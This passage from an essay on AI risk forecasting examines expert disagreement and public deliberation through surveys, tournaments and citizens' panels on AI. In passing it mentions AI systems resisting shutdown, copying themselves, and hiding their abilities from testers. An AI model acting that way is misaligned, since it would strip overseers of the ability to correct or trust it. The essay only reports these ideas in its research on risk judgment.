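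The researchers also disagreed about which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, with 35% choosing slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. A panel made up entirely of AI researchers would therefore have no shared standard for scoring a decision on whether to delay a training run.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured how much of the variation in forecasts is real disagreement. This is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. On many questions each expert gave a range as well as a central forecast. The total variation then splits into two parts:

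total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

Individual experts' uncertainty made up 49% of the total, and disagreement between experts the other 51%. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%.

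Profession explained very little of the variation in forecasts. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. So adding economists to a panel of computer scientists may widen its range of forecasts as little as adding older people to a crowd of younger ones. Place of education mattered more in Grace and colleagues' survey, where researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

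### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked more closely at how experts reason. The 111 participants, mostly academics, rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Their beliefs tended to fall into two groups. In one, future AI is a tool without goals of its own, people can switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, advanced AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

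Someone who sees AI as a tool would want a reliable off switch, while someone who sees it as an agent would look for other safeguards, because the system might not let anyone use the switch. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and industry staff 2.71.

Field's clusters, however, are groups of statements, not people. The ratings show that certain beliefs correlate, which doesn't mean that experts divide into two camps, and the academics' average ratings are mostly near the middle of the scale. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

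Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, and people who already worry about AI may be more likely to read about it. Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, ranging from a vivid near-future scenario to an ordinary news article, and their views barely changed.

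### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people who reason differently can improve one another's forecasts. From June to October 2022, its 169 specialists and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and exchanged written arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for persuading others. The median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

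Different views on whether very capable AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between the superforecasters' and specialists' estimates. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the specialists' from 2% to 6%, so the gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold.

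Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on long-run questions, where their forecasts would not soon be tested. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were, which would be consistent with their talking mostly to one another.

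The tournament was a poor test of what discussion can do, though. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other participants recalled teams of about a dozen people, mostly anonymous, who wrote in comment threads and often waited more than a week for a reply.

The institute then tried again with more contact between the two sides. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and talked on video calls over eight weeks in 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Not all of this change came from the discussion,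 since three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates cited the growing attention to AI among policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically useful thinking by 2100 (the medians were 90% and 88%). They differed in how they reasoned from there. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. The worried group trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, and the sceptics wanted to see a real system do something dangerous.

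This difference shows that experts on AI risk use different heuristics. But it didn't produce a relay search, because a move that looked like an improvement to one group often didn't look like one to the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could do things like copy themselves and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

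The participants might have done better working on safeguards than forecasting. Several sceptics found their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote of a 1% and a 25% chance that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". People who agree that the risk is too high can work on safeguards together without agreeing on its probability. The project collected their forecasts, so it doesn't show whether their different ways of reasoning would have helped with safeguards.

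### What happened to the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the tournament's early questions, including four on how well AI would do in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved, and the specialists had given 24.6%. The specialists were further off than the superforecasters on green technology. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

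The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so their errors must have partly cancelled out. This is direct evidence of useful variety among experts and skilled forecasters. But on AI, most of them erred in the same direction, so the cancelling helped little.

Later forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but it was already 3.1 hours by 8 May.

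Experts revise their views when the evidence is plain. In mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts rated AI's impact by 2040 at 7.86 on average, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, and superforecasters rated it at 7.50. By spring 2026, the gap had narrowed from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters had moved further. By then, the median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all office professionals in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2047. The two groups converged by watching AI improve, which they could do without accepting each other's arguments. They won't converge this way on a question that only a catastrophe could answer.

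Those 2050 and 2047 figures are partly forecasts of opinion, since the institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. It later corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, which had presented a forecast of what panellists will say about AI progress in 2030 as a plain probability. Experts answering such questions are estimating their colleagues' future views as well as the technology, which may make their answers more similar.

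### One method, many answers

Forecasters can disagree about a probability while using the same method to estimate it. One tournament participant estimated from memory that about an eighth of their group had copied a method from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and put in their own numbers. Carlsmith lists six conditions that would all have to hold for an AI catastrophe of a certain kind, and multiplies their probabilities. A person who gives each condition 80% gets 26%, while a person who gives each 40% gets 0.4%. Their estimates differ 64-fold, but if the list leaves out a route to catastrophe, both estimates omit it.

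The tournament's participants also shared a briefing on AI, which listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. A reader of the results pointed out that four of the seven were exactly 5%, and suspected that the specialists had stayed close to that familiar figure.

They often shared social circles too. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The worried participants in *Roots of Disagreement* came through that movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the 2025 panel. Most of the safety researchers in Field's study came from the fellowship that supported it. This doesn't show that a funder changed anyone's answer, but it does mean that the people most worried about AI catastrophe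 form a fairly close network, and that researchers often find them through one another.

Nobody has published a direct count of the heuristics AI experts use. Murphy and colleagues have material for one, because their participants explained their forecasts in 1.7 million words, most of them written by members of the public. Researchers could sort these explanations by the mechanism each describes and see which mechanisms only the public mentions.

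### What outsiders could still correct

The varied opinions of experts weaken the case for including lay people. Specialists and superforecasters alone can provide a range of estimates, and they include both people who expect slow change and people who expect a sudden takeover. On technical safeguards, experts who picture AI as a tool and experts who picture it as an agent are likely to find more of each other's mistakes than a random citizen would. Adding lay people to correct the experts' forecasts of AI progress would probably make those forecasts worse, since the public expects even slower progress.

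The case for including lay people still holds where all the camps of experts lack the same knowledge. Survey participants were chosen for their publications, their jobs in technology or policy, or their forecasting record, and such people rarely have jobs operating the kind of safeguard they discuss. In the earlier example, one adult in ten had seen staff at work learn to ignore an alarm. Suppose that only one specialist in 200 has. A panel of 20 specialists then has about a 10% chance of including such a person, however much its members disagree about extinction. Replacing ten of them with randomly chosen adults raises the chance to about 67%.

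The institute's 2026 survey may show such a gap. It found that 58.3% of the experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse at them. The public may be mistaken, but many proposed safeguards rely on a human making a difficult decision at the right moment, often when an AI system recommends the opposite. Experts who expect AI to improve human judgment are less likely to ask what happens to a safeguard if AI makes that judgment worse. A lay member who has watched colleagues stop checking the software might raise the question at once.

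The experts would also have to listen to the lay members. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the AI researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding the research. If a lay member misdescribes how a model works, a specialist with that view may stop listening before she mentions the alarm that nobody answers.

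## How public deliberations on AI measure up to the conditions

Organisers in several countries have already brought citizens together to deliberate about AI, so the models can be compared with real panels. For a panel to outdo specialists in the way Hong and Page describe, six things would have to go right:

1. The question has several possible answers, some better than others.
2. The organisers recruit from a large, varied pool and don't lose the same kind of person at every stage.
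3. Members often improve a flawed answer and seldom spoil a sound one.
4. Members reason differently, so they get stuck at different answers.
5. Members mostly agree on which of two answers is better.
6. The procedure lets members build on each other's answers, or at least compare them and keep the best.

### How the Swiss assembly found its members

The most detailed record comes from an assembly of 40 people that met over two weekends in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed the procedure. The final report is the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

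The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of those who got a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them offered to come for all four days. The organisers then drew 40 members in a lottery weighted to match the panel as closely as possible to the population in age, sex, education and political leaning.

Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and the lottery partly corrected for that. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who replied, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the panel. But the lottery had no target for interest in AI, and the organisers suspect that the technical topic put off some who felt they knew too little. They had the volunteers' answers about AI, so they could also have set targets for familiarity or worry.

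### What happened to the worry about losing control

In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were worried that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 81% who were worried about malicious uses and 59% about job losses. A random sample of 40 respondents would include about 25 who were worried about loss of control. Yet the panel did not choose it as one of its five issues, which were the role of the state, access and education, the world of work, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible use.

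The worry does appear in the preamble, which draws on the members' closing remarks. Under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", it calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, but none of the 20 proposals contains a specific measure to set such limits.

One explanation is that people can worry about something without making it their top priority. When the questionnaire asked for up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, data protection received 36% of the choices, ethics and transparency 22%, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI 21%. The framing may have mattered too. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the exercise as a question about what role people want AI to play, which invites answers about schools and jobs more than about disasters. The topics listed for the expert hearings didn't include catastrophe either. Members may also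 have thought that Switzerland could do little about models built in America and China.

The panel started with eight groups of issues. It merged some and set one aside as a separate theme, which the organisers don't name. The published record therefore doesn't show whether the members discussed loss of control and rejected it or never discussed it.

### How 40 people wrote 20 proposals

On the second day, small groups listened to experts, discussed what they heard and wrote down the issues that mattered most to them. The whole panel then held a preference vote, which led to the eight groups of issues. On the third day, every small group started from the same eight groups of issues and argued for its top five. This resembled tournament search, since everyone had the same starting point and the panel then compared the results.

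In a tournament, everyone goes back to improve the winning answer. The Swiss panel instead split into five groups with a different issue each, so only about eight people drafted the answer on any one issue. Each group probably worked much like a relay, with one person amending what another had suggested. But if one adult in ten has the work experience that a proposal needs, a random group of eight has only a 57% chance of including someone with it, compared with 98.5% for a random group of 40. In the simulations where splitting up did little harm, all the small groups worked on the same problem.

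The other 32 members could respond on the fourth day, when the whole panel debated the drafts. The panel voted when it had to choose between drafts, and the organisers edited the wording on a large screen in front of everyone. Each issue ended up with up to two proposals for society and two for politicians.

In Hong and Page's theorem, the group always adopts an improvement, because everyone can see that it is better. In the Swiss procedure, an unusual concern had to survive a small group, the preference vote, the cut to five issues, the choice of objectives and the final selection. An idea with a 70% chance at each stage would survive all five about 17% of the time. The stages also remove bad ideas, so the loss would matter less if members could reliably tell which ideas were good.

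They had no common scale for that. One proposal is for lasting funding for AI research, and another is for more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatres so that people keep meeting in person. Voting between proposals like these adds up the members' priorities. That is a reasonable way to decide how to spend public money, but it is different from recognising the better of two solutions to one problem.

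### Signs of what the members could judge

The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* quotes the claim that an assembly turns "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". The organisers surveyed 39 of the members afterwards. On average, members rated respect in the discussions 10.1 out of 11 and their satisfaction with the final report 10.4. They also left with a more favourable view of AI. These answers are good evidence that members thought the process was fair, but not that their proposals were good, since people can be equally satisfied with bad ones.

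Some of the proposals can be checked against general knowledge. One calls for a label that guarantees a work's origin through proof of human creation and a tamper-proof digital signature, for example on a blockchain. A digital signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that a person made it, because anyone can sign a text that a chatbot wrote. Proof of human creation is harder to provide, and the members didn't say where it would come from. The published programme lists expert hearings only on the first two days, so there may have been no specialist present to point out the problem when the members wrote the final text.

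Another proposal calls for an independent body to audit whether companies and users follow good practice. Anyone can see why the auditor should be independent, just as anyone can see why it matters who sets the pass mark for a safety test. Two hand-picked examples can't give an error rate, but they fit the earlier evidence that lay people judge institutions better than technical mechanisms.

### Panels that rate a fixed list

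In Fishkin's Deliberative Polls at Stanford University, participants discuss a set of policies and then rate each one privately. The discussion can change their ratings, but if somebody thinks of a better policy during it, that policy isn't on the questionnaire. Hong and Page's search model therefore hardly applies, and a defender of these polls would have to rely on arguments about voting or averaging.

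In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated about proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not chatbots or other generative AI. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use these systems. Many people have applied for a job or a flat, so the capability condition is more plausible here than for judging the risk of an AI catastrophe.

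The lab compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. A control group helps to separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of the news and of answering a survey twice. But small groups can detect only large effects. If the lab compared only the final answers, a difference between participants and controls would have to exceed about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado to stand out from chance. (Comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow these margins.)

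The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the Industry-Wide Forum, held the following month with 503 people in the United States and India. The forum was about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, and involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about medical and financial tasks but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also preferred agents that ask users about their cultural norms to agents that guess.

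The insurance worker in the earlier example knew that when approval is required, people soon approve things without reading them. Probably dozens of the 503 people had similar experience, and some may have mentioned it in their small groups. But a questionnaire has no place for a suggestion like hers, to plant errors in the queue.

The companies' involvement also affects which questions come up. In another forum, held with Meta, 300 Americans and 250 Indians considered privacy and user control in wearable AI devices, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. Both forums concerned products that companies want people to use. A company has good reason to ask how its agent should behave, but much less reason to ask whether to train a more powerful model.

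### Eleven people at a safety summit

The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 concentrated on the most advanced AI models. In the same week, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI. According to HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023), the Sortition Foundation was to select 12 members of the public at random. Eleven took part. They attended talks at the AI Fringe (public events held alongside the summit), questioned experts, tried out AI tools and wrote recommendations together.

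*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists seven recommendations, including a global governing body that brings together citizens, experts and governments, and training for workers, perhaps funded by employers. The panel also wanted something like an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models, which would protect a company's intellectual property but could be "shared openly when things go wrong".

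Of these panels' proposals, the flight recorder comes closest to the kind of improvement in Hong and Page's model. It would help explain accidents that full secrecy would leave unexplained, while exposing fewer trade secrets than full openness would. It would be useless after a catastrophe that left no investigators to read it, but it could still help if AI systems have near misses first.

The members also raised catastrophe themselves. When they reviewed the week, they said they had wanted to hear more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". Yet the AI Fringe's chapter on the panel argues that the test of government policy should be whether AI delivers public good, not whether the government prevented the worst harms. An editorial team wrote up the chapter, so it is hard to know how many of the 11 members would have put it that way. An assembly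 on catastrophe would have to make preventing the worst harms at least part of the test.

According to the AI Fringe, people who knew little about AI on Monday could add insights by Friday that the debate would otherwise have lacked. Checking this would require comparing the panel's ideas with those the specialists proposed in the same week, to find any that only the panel had. A panel this small will also usually include no one with an idea that only one person in a hundred has.

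### A thousand Americans and 136 statements

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI, asked the question closest to preventing catastrophe. In June 2023 it gave 1,000 Americans an unfinished sentence about "making AI safe for the public" and asked them what they wanted to make sure of. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a sample that matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants saw two statements at a time and picked the one they preferred, and they could add their own. The final list had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Each was scored out of 100 based on how often it won.

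These scores roughly measure shared scoring. If everybody ranked the statements alike, the top one would win every contest and score close to 100, and the bottom one would score close to 0. The top statement, that people should understand AI and not rely on it too heavily, scored 67, losing about a third of its contests. The bottom one, a call to drop regulation and let AI "run wild", scored 20. Careless clicking may account for some of the disagreement, and the statements concern many different things.

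Participants wrote all of the top five statements. If participants' and organisers' statements were equally likely to do well, that would happen about once in 330 times. So the public seems to have added something the organisers had missed, though it may only have been better wording. One of the five, that AI should help people and not hurt them, is popular because almost nobody disagrees with it.

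Ten statements were about advanced AI, such as systems that take over or develop survival instincts. As a category they ranked sixth of 15 by average score, behind oversight, understanding, governance, misuse and accuracy. But the statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" ranked third from the bottom overall, with a score of 35. Voters chose between two statements without giving reasons, so they may have doubted the danger, disliked the comparison or cared more about other things.

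Moderators also removed a statement that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because nobody could act on it. That was practical in a project about how to test language models, but in an assembly on the pace of frontier AI, the same rule would remove one of the answers members most need to consider.

Six participants later met OpenAI staff. One compared chatbots to satellite navigation, which has left people less able to find their own way. Another feared that AI would come to decide everything better than people do, governments would rely on it, and people would then lose control over their lives. In this scenario, people lose control by handing over one decision after another, without anyone building a system that seizes power. The Swiss preamble expresses a similar fear, which suggests that lay people may picture a kind of loss of control that an exercise about escaping systems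 would not cover.

### Who has asked about catastrophe

None of the five exercises was about the likelihood or prevention of an AI catastrophe. One reason is that organisers choose questions that suit a citizens' panel. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) lists the usual criteria: the issue should involve values and trade-offs, not be purely technical, and have no clear "right" answers. Hong and Page's theorem requires a single best answer, so organisers who follow these criteria pick the questions to which it applies least.

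Pop Stefanija and Heyman also ran a jury of about 20 Brussels residents, who considered how an AI system should share out electricity during a shortage. The jurors ranked households and values and set conditions for the system. The researchers conclude that the format narrowed the problems the jurors could raise. An assembly on AI catastrophe would be limited in the same way if its organisers assumed that frontier training will continue.

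Some recent exercises did address catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded how likely the audience at the March 2026 Harvard event thought a catastrophe was, but the audience chose to come and made no joint recommendations. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that members of the campaign group Project Save the World held five weekly sessions on AI risk, beginning in late October 2025, and promised to study at home before each one. In Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, they conclude that a pause in AI development would be ideal but is unrealistic, and that the world needs binding rules. Both exercises drew people who were already interested in such dangers. The Swiss assembly and the People's Panel recruited more broadly but had other topics.

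Other recent work has focused on governance in general. In spring 2026, 99 people attended a one-day assembly in Edinburgh, and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* lists proposals on skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. In a later Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, which wasn't nationally representative, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives. The Swiss members wanted the opposite. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies, was still designing a toolkit for them in September 2026. So an assembly that sets the pace of frontier AI, as Landemore and Tang propose, would have few precedents.

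| | Swiss assembly | Stanford, October 2025 | Industry-Wide Forum | People's Panel | Collective Intelligence Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What role should AI play? | Which rules for decision-making algorithms? | How should AI agents behave? | What should people make of AI, and what should be done? | What would make AI safe for the public? |
| Recruitment | 40, by weighted lottery from 177 volunteers | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | 503 in two countries | 11, chosen at random | 1,000, matched to the census |
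| Signs of capability | Sound on audits, weak on labelling | Topics close to daily life | Relied on user approval | Flight recorder | Popular additions of unknown accuracy |
| Basis for expecting varied reasoning | Targets for age, sex, education and politics | National and state samples | Two countries | Random selection, but few seats | Large sample, 44 new statements |
| Shared scoring | No common scale | Not required | Not required | Members disagreed on some points | Scores ran only from 20 to 67 |
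| How answers combined | Group drafting, then votes | Private ratings | Private ratings | Joint recommendations | Choices between pairs |
| Catastrophe | Autonomy in the preamble | Not a topic | Not a topic | Members wanted to hear more | 10 of 136 statements |

### Judging a panel without an answer key

Suppose 40 panel members vote 30 to 10 that a safeguard would work. If each member independently has a 60% chance of being right about such questions, the vote is evidence that the safeguard works, at odds of about 3,300 to 1. If each has a 40% chance, the same vote is equally strong evidence that it doesn't. Readers can't tell from the vote alone which of these panels they are looking at.

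More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because a control group can show that deliberation changed people's minds but not that it made them more accurate. Even the change may depend on who took part. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* acknowledges that comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls assumes that another random sample would not have changed its views in a dramatically different way.

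Organisers could test that assumption by running several panels at once. The Swiss organisers had enough volunteers for four panels of 40. If the four heard the same evidence and disagreed about whether a safeguard works, at least one of them would be wrong. If they agreed, they could still share a mistake, especially one from the briefing.

A narrower question would also help. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policies. Members of such a panel can disagree about fairness and still share a measure for part of the problem, because scientists can estimate how much a policy cuts emissions. An assembly on AI could work towards a target such as outside experts learning of every serious safety failure within three days. Members could then compare proposals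 by how quickly experts would learn of failures, and inspectors could later check whether they learned in time.

The organisers could also give members the earlier test of old inspection schemes with known flaws. If members judged some of the schemes on the first day and others on the last, the organisers would learn whether four days of deliberation affect how well members judge them. A good score would be a reason to trust the panel on who should inspect AI companies and how, but not on how likely a catastrophe is.

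## What briefing and discussion do to a panel's diversity

Organisers of an assembly on AI catastrophe would have to teach most members how AI models work and how testers examine them. If everybody learns this from the same speaker, they all hear the same examples and miss whatever the speaker leaves out. Briefing can therefore make each member a better judge while making the members more alike.

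### What a better-informed panel can lose

The inequality that Karge derived for voting puts a figure on this trade-off. Suppose a panel must choose between two safeguards. Before any briefing its members have a competence margin of 0.2, so each is right 60% of the time when judging alone. Briefing raises the margin to 0.3, or 65%, but leaves each member with a 15% chance of simply adopting the briefer's view. The unbriefed panel has the better guarantee if its own chance of following an opinion leader is lower by more than

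0.1 × (1 − 0.15) ÷ (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.071

The 0.1 is the amount briefing adds to the margin, and only the 85% of members who still judge for themselves benefit from it. The 1.2 is one plus the unbriefed margin, which is the panel's gain when one member stops following a mistaken leader. So the unbriefed panel does better if its members follow a leader less than about 8% of the time.

An unbriefed panel still has opinion leaders, such as a popular broadcaster or a chatbot. If one member in ten takes a view directly from the same mistaken chatbot, the briefed panel does better.

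The inequality assumes that the leader is always mistaken. Suppose each panel has 151 members and the unbriefed panel follows its leader 5% of the time. When the leaders are mistaken, the briefed panel picks the right safeguard about 90% of the time and the unbriefed panel about 96%. When the leaders are right, both panels almost always succeed. If each leader is right four times out of five, the overall success rates are about 98% and 99%, so the choice between the panels makes little difference.

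But those figures depend on members' private judgments being independent, and a shared briefing undermines that. Suppose the briefer wrongly says that testers can always tell when an AI is hiding its abilities. One member copies the briefer's preferred safeguard. Another ignores the briefer's preference, reasons carefully from the false claim and arrives at the same safeguard. In Karge's model only the first member counts as following the briefer, so even when the rate of following is 15%, a much larger share of the panel can make the same error.

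The voters in Karge's model also choose among fixed options, so the model can't show how briefing affects a search for new ones. A briefing that lists three routes to catastrophe might discourage a panel member from mentioning a fourth, or give her the words to describe it.

### Hearing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues let 144 people revise their estimates after learning others' answers. The estimates moved closer together, but their average did not become more accurate. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range, so the answers would have misled an outsider about where it lay. People also became more confident. A panel affected the same way would give politicians a confident, united recommendation that was no better than its members' first guesses.

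These participants saw answers without discussing them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a live event. Everyone wrote down answers to eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, took a minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and answered all eight again alone.

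Discussion cut the average individual's error by 31%. On the four questions that nobody discussed, a second attempt improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so the gain came from discussion rather than from a second attempt. The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. With only one or two groups, however, the agreed answers were no better than the average of those groups' own first guesses.

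Discussion made the answers within each group converge, but the groups moved apart from one another, so their errors could still cancel. When Navajas and colleagues averaged revised answers from people in different groups, the error was 26% lower than when they averaged the same number of people from fewer groups. Nobody had briefed the crowd beforehand. If a speaker had first told everyone that the Eiffel Tower was about as tall as a 50-storey building, all the groups would have started from the same error.

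Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had just averaged their numbers or followed their most confident member. None of the seven simple rules they tried was as accurate as the groups. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. That is encouraging, although arguments about the height of a tower are easier to check than arguments about an AI safeguard.

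Whether influence helps also depends on people's initial estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model in which the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy are the deciding factors. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that groups did better if some members had much more influence than others when a few wild guesses skewed the initial estimates, but that equal influence worked better when the estimates were more evenly spread.

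Suppose ten members estimate the chance of an event, and the true figure is 2%. Nine say 2% and one says 80%, so the average is 9.8%. Discussion then gives one member, chosen at random, a third of the total influence, and all ten share the rest equally. Nine times out of ten that member said 2%, and the group's figure falls to 7.2%. One time out of ten that member said 80%, and the figure rises to 33.2%. The group usually improves, but its average miss is 7.8 points, the same as before discussion. The median of the original estimates is 2%.

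Estimates of extinction risk are skewed like this. The AI researchers' mean was 16%, while their median was 5%. On such questions, a dominant speaker may do less harm than organisers fear, but taking the median is safer than hoping that the right person dominates.

### Reshuffling or moving in parallel

Deliberation can move everyone's opinion in the same direction by the same amount, or it can change people's positions relative to one another. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured the second kind of change in two online Deliberative Polls run with Meta. The 2022 poll was about the metaverse. The 2023 poll was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants in four countries, plus a control group of 1,094 people who answered the same surveys without taking part.

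Their measure, Kendall's τ, tracks whether each pair of participants keeps the same order before and after. It is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. If four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 and each then raises their rating by a point, no pair swaps and τ is 1. If only the first person's rating changes, from 2 to 7, two of the six pairs swap and τ is 0.33.

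In the generative AI poll, τ was lower among participants than in the control group on 41 of 44 questions, so deliberation did more than shift everyone in parallel. But the difference was typically small. The median τ was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for the control group, so about 34% of pairs swapped places after deliberation and 31% swapped without it. Most of the swaps came from people answering inconsistently when they took the same survey twice.

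Deliberation also narrowed the spread of opinion somewhat more than the repeated survey did. The median fall in variance was 9.3% for participants and 5.8% for the control group. In the metaverse poll, the spread grew on 39% of the questions. Neither poll is evidence that deliberation makes a varied group uniform.

But τ can't detect a shift that everyone shares. If a briefing made everyone two points keener on AI and also changed how some members ranked relative to others, τ would reflect only the change in ranking. It also leaves out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. Those people probably knew least at the start and so depended most on the briefing.

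Participants in these polls were both briefed and given time to talk, so the results don't separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the discussion. A third poll gives some indirect evidence about discussion. In 2021, 617 participants in 116 online rooms discussed American political and economic reforms, and language models rated each of their 6,232 statements. Rooms where people spoke more favourably of a proposal moved further towards it, including the participants who had said nothing about the proposal.

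That effect was stronger when speakers backed their points with examples or anecdotes. Novel points had no such detectable effect, though Goyal and colleagues warn that their measure of novelty may be at fault. If the finding holds, it is a problem for the search argument, which needs groups to take up ideas that are new to them. A member who has watched colleagues ignore an alarm would benefit from telling the story in detail, but so would a member whose striking story is completely unrepresentative.

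This poll had no control group, and the briefing may have shaped both what people said and how their views changed. Organisers could separate the effects of briefing and discussion by randomly assigning volunteers to read the briefing, discuss the issue, do both or do neither.

### The Swiss briefings

On the first day of the Swiss assembly, Marcel Salathé explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and the issues around open models and Swiss initiatives. Salathé is a professor at EPFL and co-directs its AI Center, which initiated the assembly and helped fund it. He spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. Two members of parliament, from the Centre and the Greens, also spoke about regulation and digital sovereignty.

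Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 in the exit survey, according to the EPFL AI Center's final report. But newcomers can notice a speaker's slant more easily than a missing topic.

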